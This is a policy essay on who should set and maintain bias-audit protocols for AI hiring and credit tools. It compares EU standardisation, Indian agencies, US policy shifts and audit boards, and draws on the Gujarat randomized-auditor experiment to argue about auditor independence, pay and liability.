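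A regulator can enforce a text that somebody else wrote, so its enforcement powers alone don't mean it should own the protocol. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, for example, and most American states have made it law. Agencies may also lack technical skill, as New York's formulas and its reviews of published audits showed.

The point about voters is much stronger, but it supports public control of the tolerance, not of every formula. Few people have a political opinion on how many random samples an auditor should draw to estimate a Shapley value. Voters' power to replace officials also means they can elect one who abandons the protocol.

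### The case for a standards body

Most of a protocol is technical detail, which the people who build and test AI systems know best. A standards committee made up of these people is less likely than a government agency to write a test that nobody can run. Because the committee works by consensus, companies will have accepted much of the text before it is published. The committee also doesn't change when the government does, and its standards can apply in several countries, so a seller in Bengaluru could test a hiring tool once and show the result to customers in Berlin and Toronto.

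However, this expertise does not give a committee a mandate to set the tolerance. Consensus is slow, and it favours organisations that can pay someone to attend meetings for years. International reach also depends on how similar the laws are. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management but judged it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act differed in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

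### How a request becomes a harmonised standard

The EU is the best test of the standards-body case because it has relied on such bodies for decades. Since 1985 its product laws have generally stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. For high-risk AI systems, the process works like this:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, listing the legal requirements that the standards must cover.
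2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers, but they don't vote or draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, and normally hold a formal vote afterwards.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

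Citation creates a presumption of conformity. In its guide to the AI standards, the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof: a provider that follows the standard counts as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless a public authority shows otherwise.

If the Commission cited the draft bias standard, prEN 18283, as it stands, an authority that thought a provider's chosen tolerance too lenient would have to make the case against it. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after citation, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

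### Missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. According to EPRS, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would still see each draft before public comment. If the response to the public draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

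The last measure saves time but disadvantages the people who comment. If a disability organisation pointed out that a formula could not detect discrimination against its members, the committee could publish the formula anyway and start work on a correction afterwards. Meanwhile, the Commission could cite the uncorrected version, and providers could rely on it.

The EU also postponed parts of the law, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit moved to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Napolitano reports that the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. That was 41 months after the original request, which had allowed 23 months for the whole set. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so auditors still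 had no European standard for measuring bias cited in the Journal.

The Commission is partly to blame, because it sent the first request before the Act was final and set a very optimistic timetable. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for a European standard at six years, which the Commission now wants to cut to four. Counting from the original request, six years would end in May 2029, after both of the new dates, and four years would end in May 2027, about seven months before the hiring rules apply. JTC 21 may therefore not be unusually slow, but even four years is too long for a test catalogue that needs a new edition every year.

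### Who writes the drafts

The evidence on industry's share of the committee conflicts. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The later claim came from a questionnaire that a committee task group launched in March 2025, and the Commission added that it had no official statistics.

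Both statements could be true if industry members were less likely to answer the questionnaire. Suppose a committee has 180 members from industry and 120 others. If a quarter of the industry members and half of the others answer, 45 of the 105 respondents will be from industry, so industry will appear to have 43 per cent of the seats when it has 60. "Independent" is also a loose category, since it could include a consultant whose clients are technology companies.

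Outsiders can see from the membership list which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing a colleague's name or affiliation when they use unminuted information, unless the colleague agrees. The rule can encourage frank discussion, but it also means a company's employees could help write the test for its own product without the public knowing.

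Four organisations receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. Their average grants come to about €4.2 million a year for standards of every kind, not just AI. They have some influence on the committee. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that produced the quality management standard, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But the Commission concedes that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hold such organisations back. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business groups call for stronger representation of small firms in the reform.

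The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons for engineers from hiring software companies to help the committee decide how to handle tied scores, but they don't justify letting those engineers set the tolerance, because their employers' products will have to meet it.

### Should engineers settle questions of rights?

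BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, recommends in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the EU bar the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values. BEUC also wants laws to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

But technical clauses can affect people's rights too. An engineer's decision about how to count tied scores, for example, may determine whether the audit shows a disadvantage for women.

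If a committee avoids such choices, someone else has to make them. The legislature left the measure and the tolerance to JTC 21, whose draft leaves both to the provider of the system being tested. Applicants would be better off if engineers chose a measure in public.

The Commission could refuse to cite such a text. Its checklist for reviewing standards includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible, so letting the provider choose its own tolerance is a strong reason to send the draft back. But the Commission holds that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the law's objectives, so it could point out the gap but not fill it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems they found.

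### Access to the texts, and the Ombudsman's decision

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through their national members. Charging for the text helps pay for the work, but a rejected job applicant may have to buy the rules before she can argue that an employer broke them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest exists in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but argues that they become part of the law only once they are cited. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions therefore remain outside the ruling, and the Commission says it must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

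Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but critics can comment more usefully if they know which alternatives the committee rejected. If JTC 21 had considered a fixed tolerance for hiring tools and dropped it after sellers objected, the public would have no right to know.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes. Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry that September and asked to inspect Commission documents. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that standards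 underwent a meaningful review before approval. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency.

The decision is a fair answer to the charge that the Commission neglected its duties, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the system is good. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, while CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set many of their own rules and are not bound by her suggestions.

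### Common specifications

As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications". It can do this if, for example, the standards bodies miss the deadline or their standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow harmonised standards. A provider may choose another solution, but must show that it is at least as good. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

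In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications for the Act. It would consider guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed a new standardisation regulation that would clarify when it can use such specifications, set clearer deadlines and let other organisations contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software, and writes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies.

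Sweden's National Board of Trade is more cautious. Its *Common Specifications* recommends the fallback only for well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness in drafting. This caution is reasonable, since officials writing in a hurry could produce a worse text than a committee that finishes late.

But the risk is much smaller for a specification that settles only political questions. The Commission could set a tolerance for hiring tools and choose the measure it applies to, and leave the formulas, sampling and test data to JTC 21. The text would be a few pages long, and officials could consult widely on it without delaying the technical work.

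### India: four public bodies and no tolerance

In India, public bodies are already responsible for almost every part of an audit protocol. TEC, under the communications ministry, wrote the fairness standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards, under the consumer affairs ministry, adopted ISO/IEC 42001. CERT-In, under the IT ministry, issued the security audit guidelines that also cover bias, and keeps the list of approved cybersecurity auditors. The IT ministry is in charge of AI policy.

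Being public does not by itself make agencies good at making political choices. None of these bodies has yet set a tolerance for bias, so an Indian employer could satisfy all three texts with a tool that selects women at half the rate of men.

Speed is the better argument for the Indian approach. TEC consulted on a draft in 2022 and published its standard in 2023, whereas Europe's bias draft reached public comment more than three years after the Commission's request. The comparison favours TEC unfairly, because companies have less reason to contest a voluntary standard than one that creates a legal presumption. Still, a small public body with a narrow task can evidently publish a usable first version quickly.

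However, divided responsibility makes revision harder. If TEC extends its standard to language models, CERT-In need not update its guidelines to match, so auditors could face two definitions of a fairness test. The IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government. That group could start by having CERT-In specify which edition of TEC's procedure its audits must use for fairness, and by deciding which ministry sets the fairness tolerance for hiring.

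### The United States: when policy changes

Recent events in the United States show the risk of leaving a protocol to agencies that answer to the president. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on how employers should check AI hiring tools for adverse impact. In April an executive order made enforcing disparate-impact law a low priority for federal agencies, and in September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines.

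If the EEOC had published a protocol in 2023 that used the impact ratio to trigger further inquiry, by 2026 the agency would have been under instruction to treat that trigger as constitutionally suspect. Employers that had built their record-keeping around it would not have known whether to continue.

NIST has faced political pressure over its work even though it has no power to regulate employers. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. A laboratory that measures error rates by sex and region of birth could face similar pressure.

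This is only a limited argument against agency ownership. The Uniform Guidelines were an agency text, and they guided employers for 47 years before the 2025 order, under presidents of both parties. Few technical standards last so long. One reason to choose an agency is that elected governments should be able to change rules about fairness between groups. Employers still need protection from sudden change, and a tolerance set in a statute, or in a rule that takes a public consultation to amend, gives them more of it than guidance that officials can delete from a website.

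State laws can be unstable as well. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it in August 2025, before it took effect. The 2024 text also relied on other organisations' work. A company that corrected a violation could defend itself partly by showing that it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, neither of which sets a tolerance.

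### An independent audit standards board

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, by Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), argues that writing more audit standards can do harm by multiplying inconsistent standards that nobody follows. It proposes a permanent board that would develop audit methods and update them as the technology changes. The paper cites aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting as fields with institutions that maintain their standards. It also recommends that audits cover a system's development as well as the finished product.

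Financial auditing is a useful model. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to write the standards for audits of listed companies, which the accounting profession had previously written itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and must approve its standards, and fees from companies and brokers pay for most of its work. Only two of its five members may be, or have been, certified public accountants.

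A board for AI audits could combine public authority with technical skill in a similar way. Specialists would draft the test methods, but most of its members would have no current ties to auditees or audit firms. The board would publish its votes, its members' interests and the alternatives it rejected, and its standards would be free to read. If it cost €6 million a year and 3,000 sellers of high-risk systems shared the bill in proportion to their sales, they would pay an average of €2,000 each a year.

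A board can also have the weaknesses of both a government agency and a standards body. Politicians could fill it with allies, and the specialists who draft its texts might hope to work for the companies they test. A statute does not guarantee independence either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate dropped that part. A new board for AI would need years to recruit staff and earn trust, so it could not help with the European rules that apply from December 2027.

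### Dividing the work

Much of the disagreement over ownership disappears if different organisations own different tasks.

| Task | Owner | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the deciding measure and the tolerance | Legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute | Public consultation before any change |
| Writing test methods | Standards body or audit standards board | Declared interests, free texts and a fixed deadline |
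| Running reference tests | Public laboratory | A second laboratory that can run the same tests |
| Approving auditors | Accreditation body supervised by the regulator | No income from the audits it oversees |

The laboratory that runs the tests should be separate from the committee that writes the methods, because people who designed a test may be slow to report that it doesn't work. NIST's face recognition evaluations show that a public laboratory can run such tests for many years. The organisation that approves auditors should not sell them training or standards, because it would then gain by approving as many auditors as possible.

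Dividing the work also preserves much of a standards body's international reach without requiring countries to agree about fairness. Suppose Germany sets a tolerance of 0.85 for hiring tools and another country sets 0.75. If both use the same formula, sampling rules and edition of the test catalogue, a seller can test its tool once. A tool whose ratio was clearly 0.80 would fail in Germany and pass in the other country, and anyone could see that the results differed because of the laws.

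People will still disagree about which choices are political and which are technical. Testing each new method on already audited systems during the yearly revision could settle most of these disagreements. If more than, say, 5 per cent of the verdicts changed, the regulator would have to approve the method. Otherwise the drafters could adopt it themselves.

If the drafters miss their deadline, the regulator should also be able to issue a temporary method that lapses when theirs is ready. The EU's common specifications already work much like this, but the Commission can choose whether to use them, and it has let two deadlines pass without doing so. A law that fixed the date on which a temporary method must appear would help companies plan and give the members of a slow committee a reason to finish.

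## Private auditors: competence, independence and pay

A legislature can set the tolerance and a public laboratory can run reference tests, but private firms will probably carry out most audits of individual employers and lenders, because few agencies have the staff. These firms must be able to find a fault and free to report it. Schemes for admitting auditors mostly check competence. The best evidence on freedom to report comes from pollution audits in India. Qualified auditors there often filed false results, but they reported far more honestly under a system in which their clients no longer chose or paid them.

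### Three ways to admit an auditor

Accreditation applies to organisations, and its most developed form for AI covers management systems. An accreditation body assesses a certification firm, which then audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, is developing accreditation for this work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what auditors must know about it.

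A firm accredited to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 may never calculate a selection rate, since the standard requires no particular test result. A firm that tests hiring tools does work closer to a laboratory's, so ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, would suit it better. But accreditation bodies approve laboratories for defined tests, so they need a protocol before they can approve anyone for bias audits.

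Under empanelment, a government agency sets its own entry tests and publishes a list of the firms that pass. The agency can design the tests around the work it wants done and remove a bad auditor itself. However, the list's reliability depends on the tests, and an agency that knows little about statistics may admit firms that also lack this knowledge.

Individual certification shows that a person has completed a course or passed an examination. Business Standard's *EC-Council launches industry's first hands-on AI audit certification* (2026) announces one example, the Certified AI Governance Auditor, whose course teaches people to test controls, examine evidence, assess outcomes and document findings. The text is EC-Council's own press release, so "industry's first" is advertising. A certificate stays with its holder when she changes jobs, but it gives her little protection if her employer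 wants to keep a client. For example, her director may sign a pass even though she found an impact ratio of 0.6.

| Route | Who is assessed | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A firm | Competence and consistency in a defined method | Work outside that method |
| Empanelment | A firm | Performance in a government agency's tests | Skills the agency does not test |
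| Individual certification | A person | Knowledge and training | Pressure from an employer or client |

### How CERT-In admits cybersecurity auditors

India's CERT-In combines the second and third routes. The January 2020 edition of its rules (CERT-In, 2020) requires a firm to have at least five people who can carry out technical security tests, staff with recognised security qualifications, and at least five completed audits. The firm must also submit two real audit reports, in which it may hide only financial information.

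The firm then takes two practical tests. In the first, it receives copies of computer systems with planted faults and must report at least 90 per cent of the faults. In the second, it attacks an online test system, with the same pass mark. It gets at most two attempts at each test, and after two failures it must wait a year before applying again. Finally, a committee interviews the audit team and a government agency checks the backgrounds of the firm and its technical staff. Successful firms join the panel for three years.

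These tests are much better evidence of skill than a list of qualifications, because CERT-In knows which faults are there. But it gives minor and serious faults equal weight, so a firm that finds 18 of 20 passes even if it misses the two most dangerous. It also lets firms report any number of faults and counts only those that match its list, so false alarms are not penalised. Repeated attempts also help weaker firms. If each test has 20 faults and a firm has an 85 per cent chance of finding each one, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt and a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

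Firms on the panel must follow CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), whose scope includes audits of AI systems. A firm may send only staff it has declared to CERT-In. It may not subcontract or send freelancers, interns or people working out their notice. After the auditors sign the report, a manager from outside the audit team reviews and signs it, followed by the head of the firm. The guidelines discourage audits that rely solely on automated tools.

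CERT-In states that auditors' fees should not depend on the result, or on the submission or approval of the closure report, which confirms that the auditee has dealt with the findings. Auditors should tell CERT-In if a client pressures them. Under the guidelines, a firm also has a conflict of interest if it audits controls that it helped to install or will be paid to repair.

Audit firms face four grades of sanction. A first adverse report, for missing one or two vulnerabilities, puts the firm on a watch list with a warning. Repeated failures lead to suspension, and malpractice or substandard work leads to removal from the panel. Breach of trust or damage to a client's systems can lead to legal action. CERT-In may also join an audit to judge its quality. AZB & Partners' *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* (2025) observes that the sanctions fall mainly on auditors, not on the organisations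 they audit.

CERT-In can suspend an auditor solely because a client gave adverse feedback on its technical competence. This is worrying because a client has most reason to complain about an auditor who found more problems than the client wanted. Under the 2020 rules, CERT-In can respond to a complaint more fairly by setting the firm a special practical test. It should do this, or have someone repeat part of the disputed audit, before suspending an auditor over a client's complaint.

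### An entry test for bias and explanations

CERT-In's AI guidelines of November 2026 also cover bias and explainability, but the 2020 entry tests measure only whether a firm can find and exploit security faults. A firm could pass them even if none of its staff could calculate a confidence interval.

An equivalent test for bias would give each firm hiring tools whose behaviour the examiners know. One tool might deduct points for career breaks, and another might treat everyone alike. The examiners would remove rejected applicants from some tools' logs to see whether the firm noticed. Other tools would come with so few records that the only correct verdict was "not established".

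False alarms must count against a firm in this test. Under CERT-In's scoring, a firm that called all 20 tools biased when only ten were would get full marks, because it would have found every planted fault. The examiners should also mark each verdict against the result the protocol gives on the records supplied, not against the tool's long-run behaviour. A fair tool can fail on a particular set of records by chance, and an auditor who correctly reports that failure has done nothing wrong.

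The examiners could test an auditor's skill with explanations by training a model to favour CVs that mention rowing, then supplying letters that attribute its decisions to qualifications. A competent auditor should discover that the letters omit the real cause. The examiners could also supply two explanations that conflict only because they use different baselines, and ask the auditor to find the reason for the conflict.

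Few people have all the necessary skills, so the panel should approve teams for named types of system. A team that tests credit models with 12 inputs well may not know how to run a paired test on a language model. A three-year term is too long if the test catalogue changes every year. Firms should take a short extra test whenever a new edition covers technology they have not audited before.

### When the auditee picks and pays

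An auditor who depends on the auditee for work has a reason to please it, even without a bribe. If clients prefer firms that rarely fail anyone, a reputation for leniency will bring in more business than a reputation for rigour.

A fee that does not depend on the result removes only part of this pressure. Suppose an auditor makes €4,000 profit a year from each client, and satisfied clients stay for five years. An auditor who reports a failure in the first year still collects that year's fee but may lose €16,000 in profit over the next four years. CERT-In recommends contracts of two to three years for critical applications, which protects auditors in the early years, but the pressure returns before each renewal.

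Price competition makes the problem worse. A client that wants only a certificate has no reason to pay for 100 hours of testing if a rival will issue one after 20. Honest firms then lose the contract, work at a loss or test less.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under these conditions. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified the teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

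Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
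2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the probability, but the visits were unannounced.
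4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions at the factories.

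| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants: auditors' share minus re-checkers' share | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it).

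The result is not explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system, because the same firms reported differently under each system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems over the two years and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

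This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues point out that those factories had long records of violations, which is good reason to think the readings were real, but the size of the fall remains uncertain.

The experiment also cannot show how much each part contributed, because the factories received all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, though the researchers did not randomise that part. They argue that the parts support one another, because an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-checked them, and factories could keep choosing lenient firms if auditors were not assigned at random.

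The researchers tentatively put the costs at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, a set fee and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and the regulator introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. The experiment lasted only two years, which is too short to rule out that auditors and re-checkers would eventually learn to collude.

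### What carries over to AI

New York's law requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay one. This creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. The Gujarat auditors had degrees and certificates, and a regulator could ban them, so stricter entry requirements alone are unlikely to make AI auditors honest.

Re-checks should work at least as well for calculations as for pollution readings, which can differ between two honest teams because pollution changes from day to day. If the auditee has sealed the records and fingerprinted the system, a second team that recalculates the selection rates should get exactly the same figures. Such a re-check requires a protocol, because without one nobody can tell an honest disagreement from a false report.

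Re-checks can still rely on false data. An engineering college could measure a chimney's emissions with its own instruments, but a second AI auditor may receive the same incomplete log as the first. The re-checkers therefore need the right to draw their own sample and send unannounced test applications.

The cost of re-checks is modest. If repeating an audit takes half as much work as the original, re-checking one in five adds 10 per cent to the total bill. At that rate, an auditor who falsified five reports in a year would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one being re-checked.

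A flat fee would not suit AI systems, because a points table is much cheaper to audit than a language model connected to a company's email. The pool could publish a fee scale based on the type of system, the number of decisions and the number of sites. It could raise the money through a levy on auditees, so employers would still pay for audits but could not withhold payment from a particular auditor.

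Auditors also need time to learn an unfamiliar system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of longer than a year may be better where an auditor faces a large fixed cost at the start, as in financial auditing. Three years would be reasonable for a complicated hiring platform, if neither side could end the assignment without the regulator's consent.

Companies will object that a randomly chosen auditor may also work for a competitor. They should be able to reject an auditor only for a stated conflict of interest. Suppose one auditor in five is lenient and everyone in the industry knows which ones. A company that can reject two auditors without explanation raises its chance of getting a lenient one from 20 to 49 per cent.

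Honest reports may have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat. The dirtiest factories there had reason to fear losing their electricity, whereas New York's law has no pass mark and the city long did little to enforce it. Employers might still respond to a low ratio that is reported honestly, because of the risk of lawsuits or bad publicity, but the Gujarat experiment provides no evidence about that.

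### When an outside audit is compulsory

Assigning auditors at random works only if companies cannot avoid the audit. A seller that is allowed to assess its own tool has little reason to accept the findings of an auditor it did not choose.

The EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and welfare. Under Article 43, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system complies. Biometric systems are the main exception on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Their providers may assess them only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require a notified body too.

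Even then, the provider generally chooses the notified body and pays it. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, but these bodies compete for customers much as Gujarat's auditors did.

Self-assessment is practical because providers know their systems and can start at once, while Europe would struggle to find enough outside auditors for every CV-screening tool. The Act lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring and the other uses on the list, after considering how well self-assessment works and how much capacity those bodies have. But the Commission will learn little about how well self-assessment works if nobody checks the results.

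A cheap first step would be to apply Gujarat's re-checks to self-assessments. If independent teams repeated a random 5 per cent of them each year, authorities would learn how often providers' figures were wrong and could require outside audits for the types of system with the worst results.

India's central bank and securities regulator require the companies they supervise to use CERT-In's panel for cybersecurity audits, according to AZB & Partners. A regulator could likewise require lenders to use a panel of bias auditors, without waiting for a general AI law. It would have to assign the auditors itself, though, because CERT-In lets the company being audited choose.

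### The UK bets on a profession

The UK chose to begin with individuals. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the science and technology ministry (DSIT), counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects a contribution of more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK overcomes the barriers to adopting AI. These figures cover all kinds of assurance, and outside auditors make up a relatively small part of the market.

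DSIT is frank about quality. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but buyers cannot easily judge them, and no organisation with UKAS accreditation issues one. The roadmap compares professional certification or registration with two alternatives, and finds both premature:

- Certifying an audit process, such as a procedure for bias audits, would make different firms' work more consistent. But best practice is still changing, so a certificate could imply agreement that does not exist and discourage firms from improving their methods. It can also be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for the security of computer products, takes an average of six months to a year.
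- Accrediting audit firms could make them more credible and help them sell abroad. But the firms offer very different services, and few standards exist against which anyone could assess them.

Professional certification is more practical because people can start training before every test method is settled. It also addresses a shortage that assurance firms report. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand the technology, the law, particular industries and the effects of AI on society, and that firms mostly train them in-house. DSIT thought it too early to create a regulated profession and proposed that a consortium develop a skills framework first. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

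The consortium now exists. *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory among the members and BCS as chair. In their first year, the members are to make recommendations on a future profession, including whether to certify or register practitioners. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the trade association will lead an industry advisory group, while BCS leads the work on professionalisation. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

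BCS has relevant experience, but it has already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it sells certifications. Someone with no interest in the outcome should decide whether the new profession needs certificates and who may sell them.

The roadmap's larger weakness is that it mainly addresses incompetence. It proposes ways to improve auditors' skills and access to information, but its preferred route lets the client choose and pay the auditor. In Gujarat, certified teams reported false results under that arrangement. The consortium could address this cheaply by running a trial in which a public body randomly assigns auditors to a few dozen volunteer companies and has other teams repeat some of the work.

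### Auditors before standards

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they are set to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors must check.

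The timetable implements a voluntary accord from September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but she is right on this point.

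Hiring early helps somewhat because auditors need time to learn how a large developer works, but the companies may agree a narrow scope now and treat it as final. Each contract should state that the January standards will apply as soon as they appear, that the auditor may extend the scope to cover them, and that the company may not dismiss the auditor for doing so. It should also exclude any firm that helped design the controls. Desai uses this example to show how an apparently independent report can mislead.

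### Credibility that nobody has earned

A bad audit can be worse than none, because buyers may rely on it instead of making their own checks. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools are unacceptable, and auditors pass all 80 acceptable ones. If lenient auditors also pass 16 of the unacceptable tools, 17 per cent of the 96 certified tools are unacceptable, and a buyer who insists on a certificate does little better than one who picks at random from all 100. If the auditors pass only two of the unacceptable tools, the share falls to 2.4 per cent.

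More people are starting to rely on such certificates. techUK reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, and that insurers consider assurance practices when deciding on cover. A false pass can therefore lower a company's insurance premium as well as reassure its customers.

Restricting what firms can say in their advertising helps a little. CERT-In allows panel firms to use only one approved sentence about their relationship with the agency, and forbids them to use its logo without written permission. A bias protocol could similarly restrict what auditees say. An employer that advertised its audit would have to state the verdict, the version tested and what the auditor did not examine, and link to the full report. The regulator should also publish how often each auditor passes systems and how often re-checks contradict its verdicts, since re-checks can show whether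 an auditor that passes everyone is lax or just has good clients.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

Liability could make auditors more careful, but the people harmed by a wrong verdict often have no contract with them. If a negligent auditor passes a hiring tool that then wrongly rejects 500 applicants, and each loses €2,000, their losses total €1 million. The employer may be able to sue the auditor under their contract for its own losses, but the applicants would have to show that the auditor owed them a duty.

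Courts have been cautious about imposing such duties on financial auditors. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the accounts to buy shares. Rejected applicants differ from these investors because bias audits exist largely to protect applicants, but a court might not accept that distinction unless the law states it.

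India leaves auditors' liability mostly to contracts. AZB & Partners report that the auditee may include liability clauses. Only the agency, CERT-In, is guaranteed protection, because the July 2025 guidelines require auditors to indemnify it against third-party claims. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless a member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The requirement does not cover self-assessments, because they involve no notified body.

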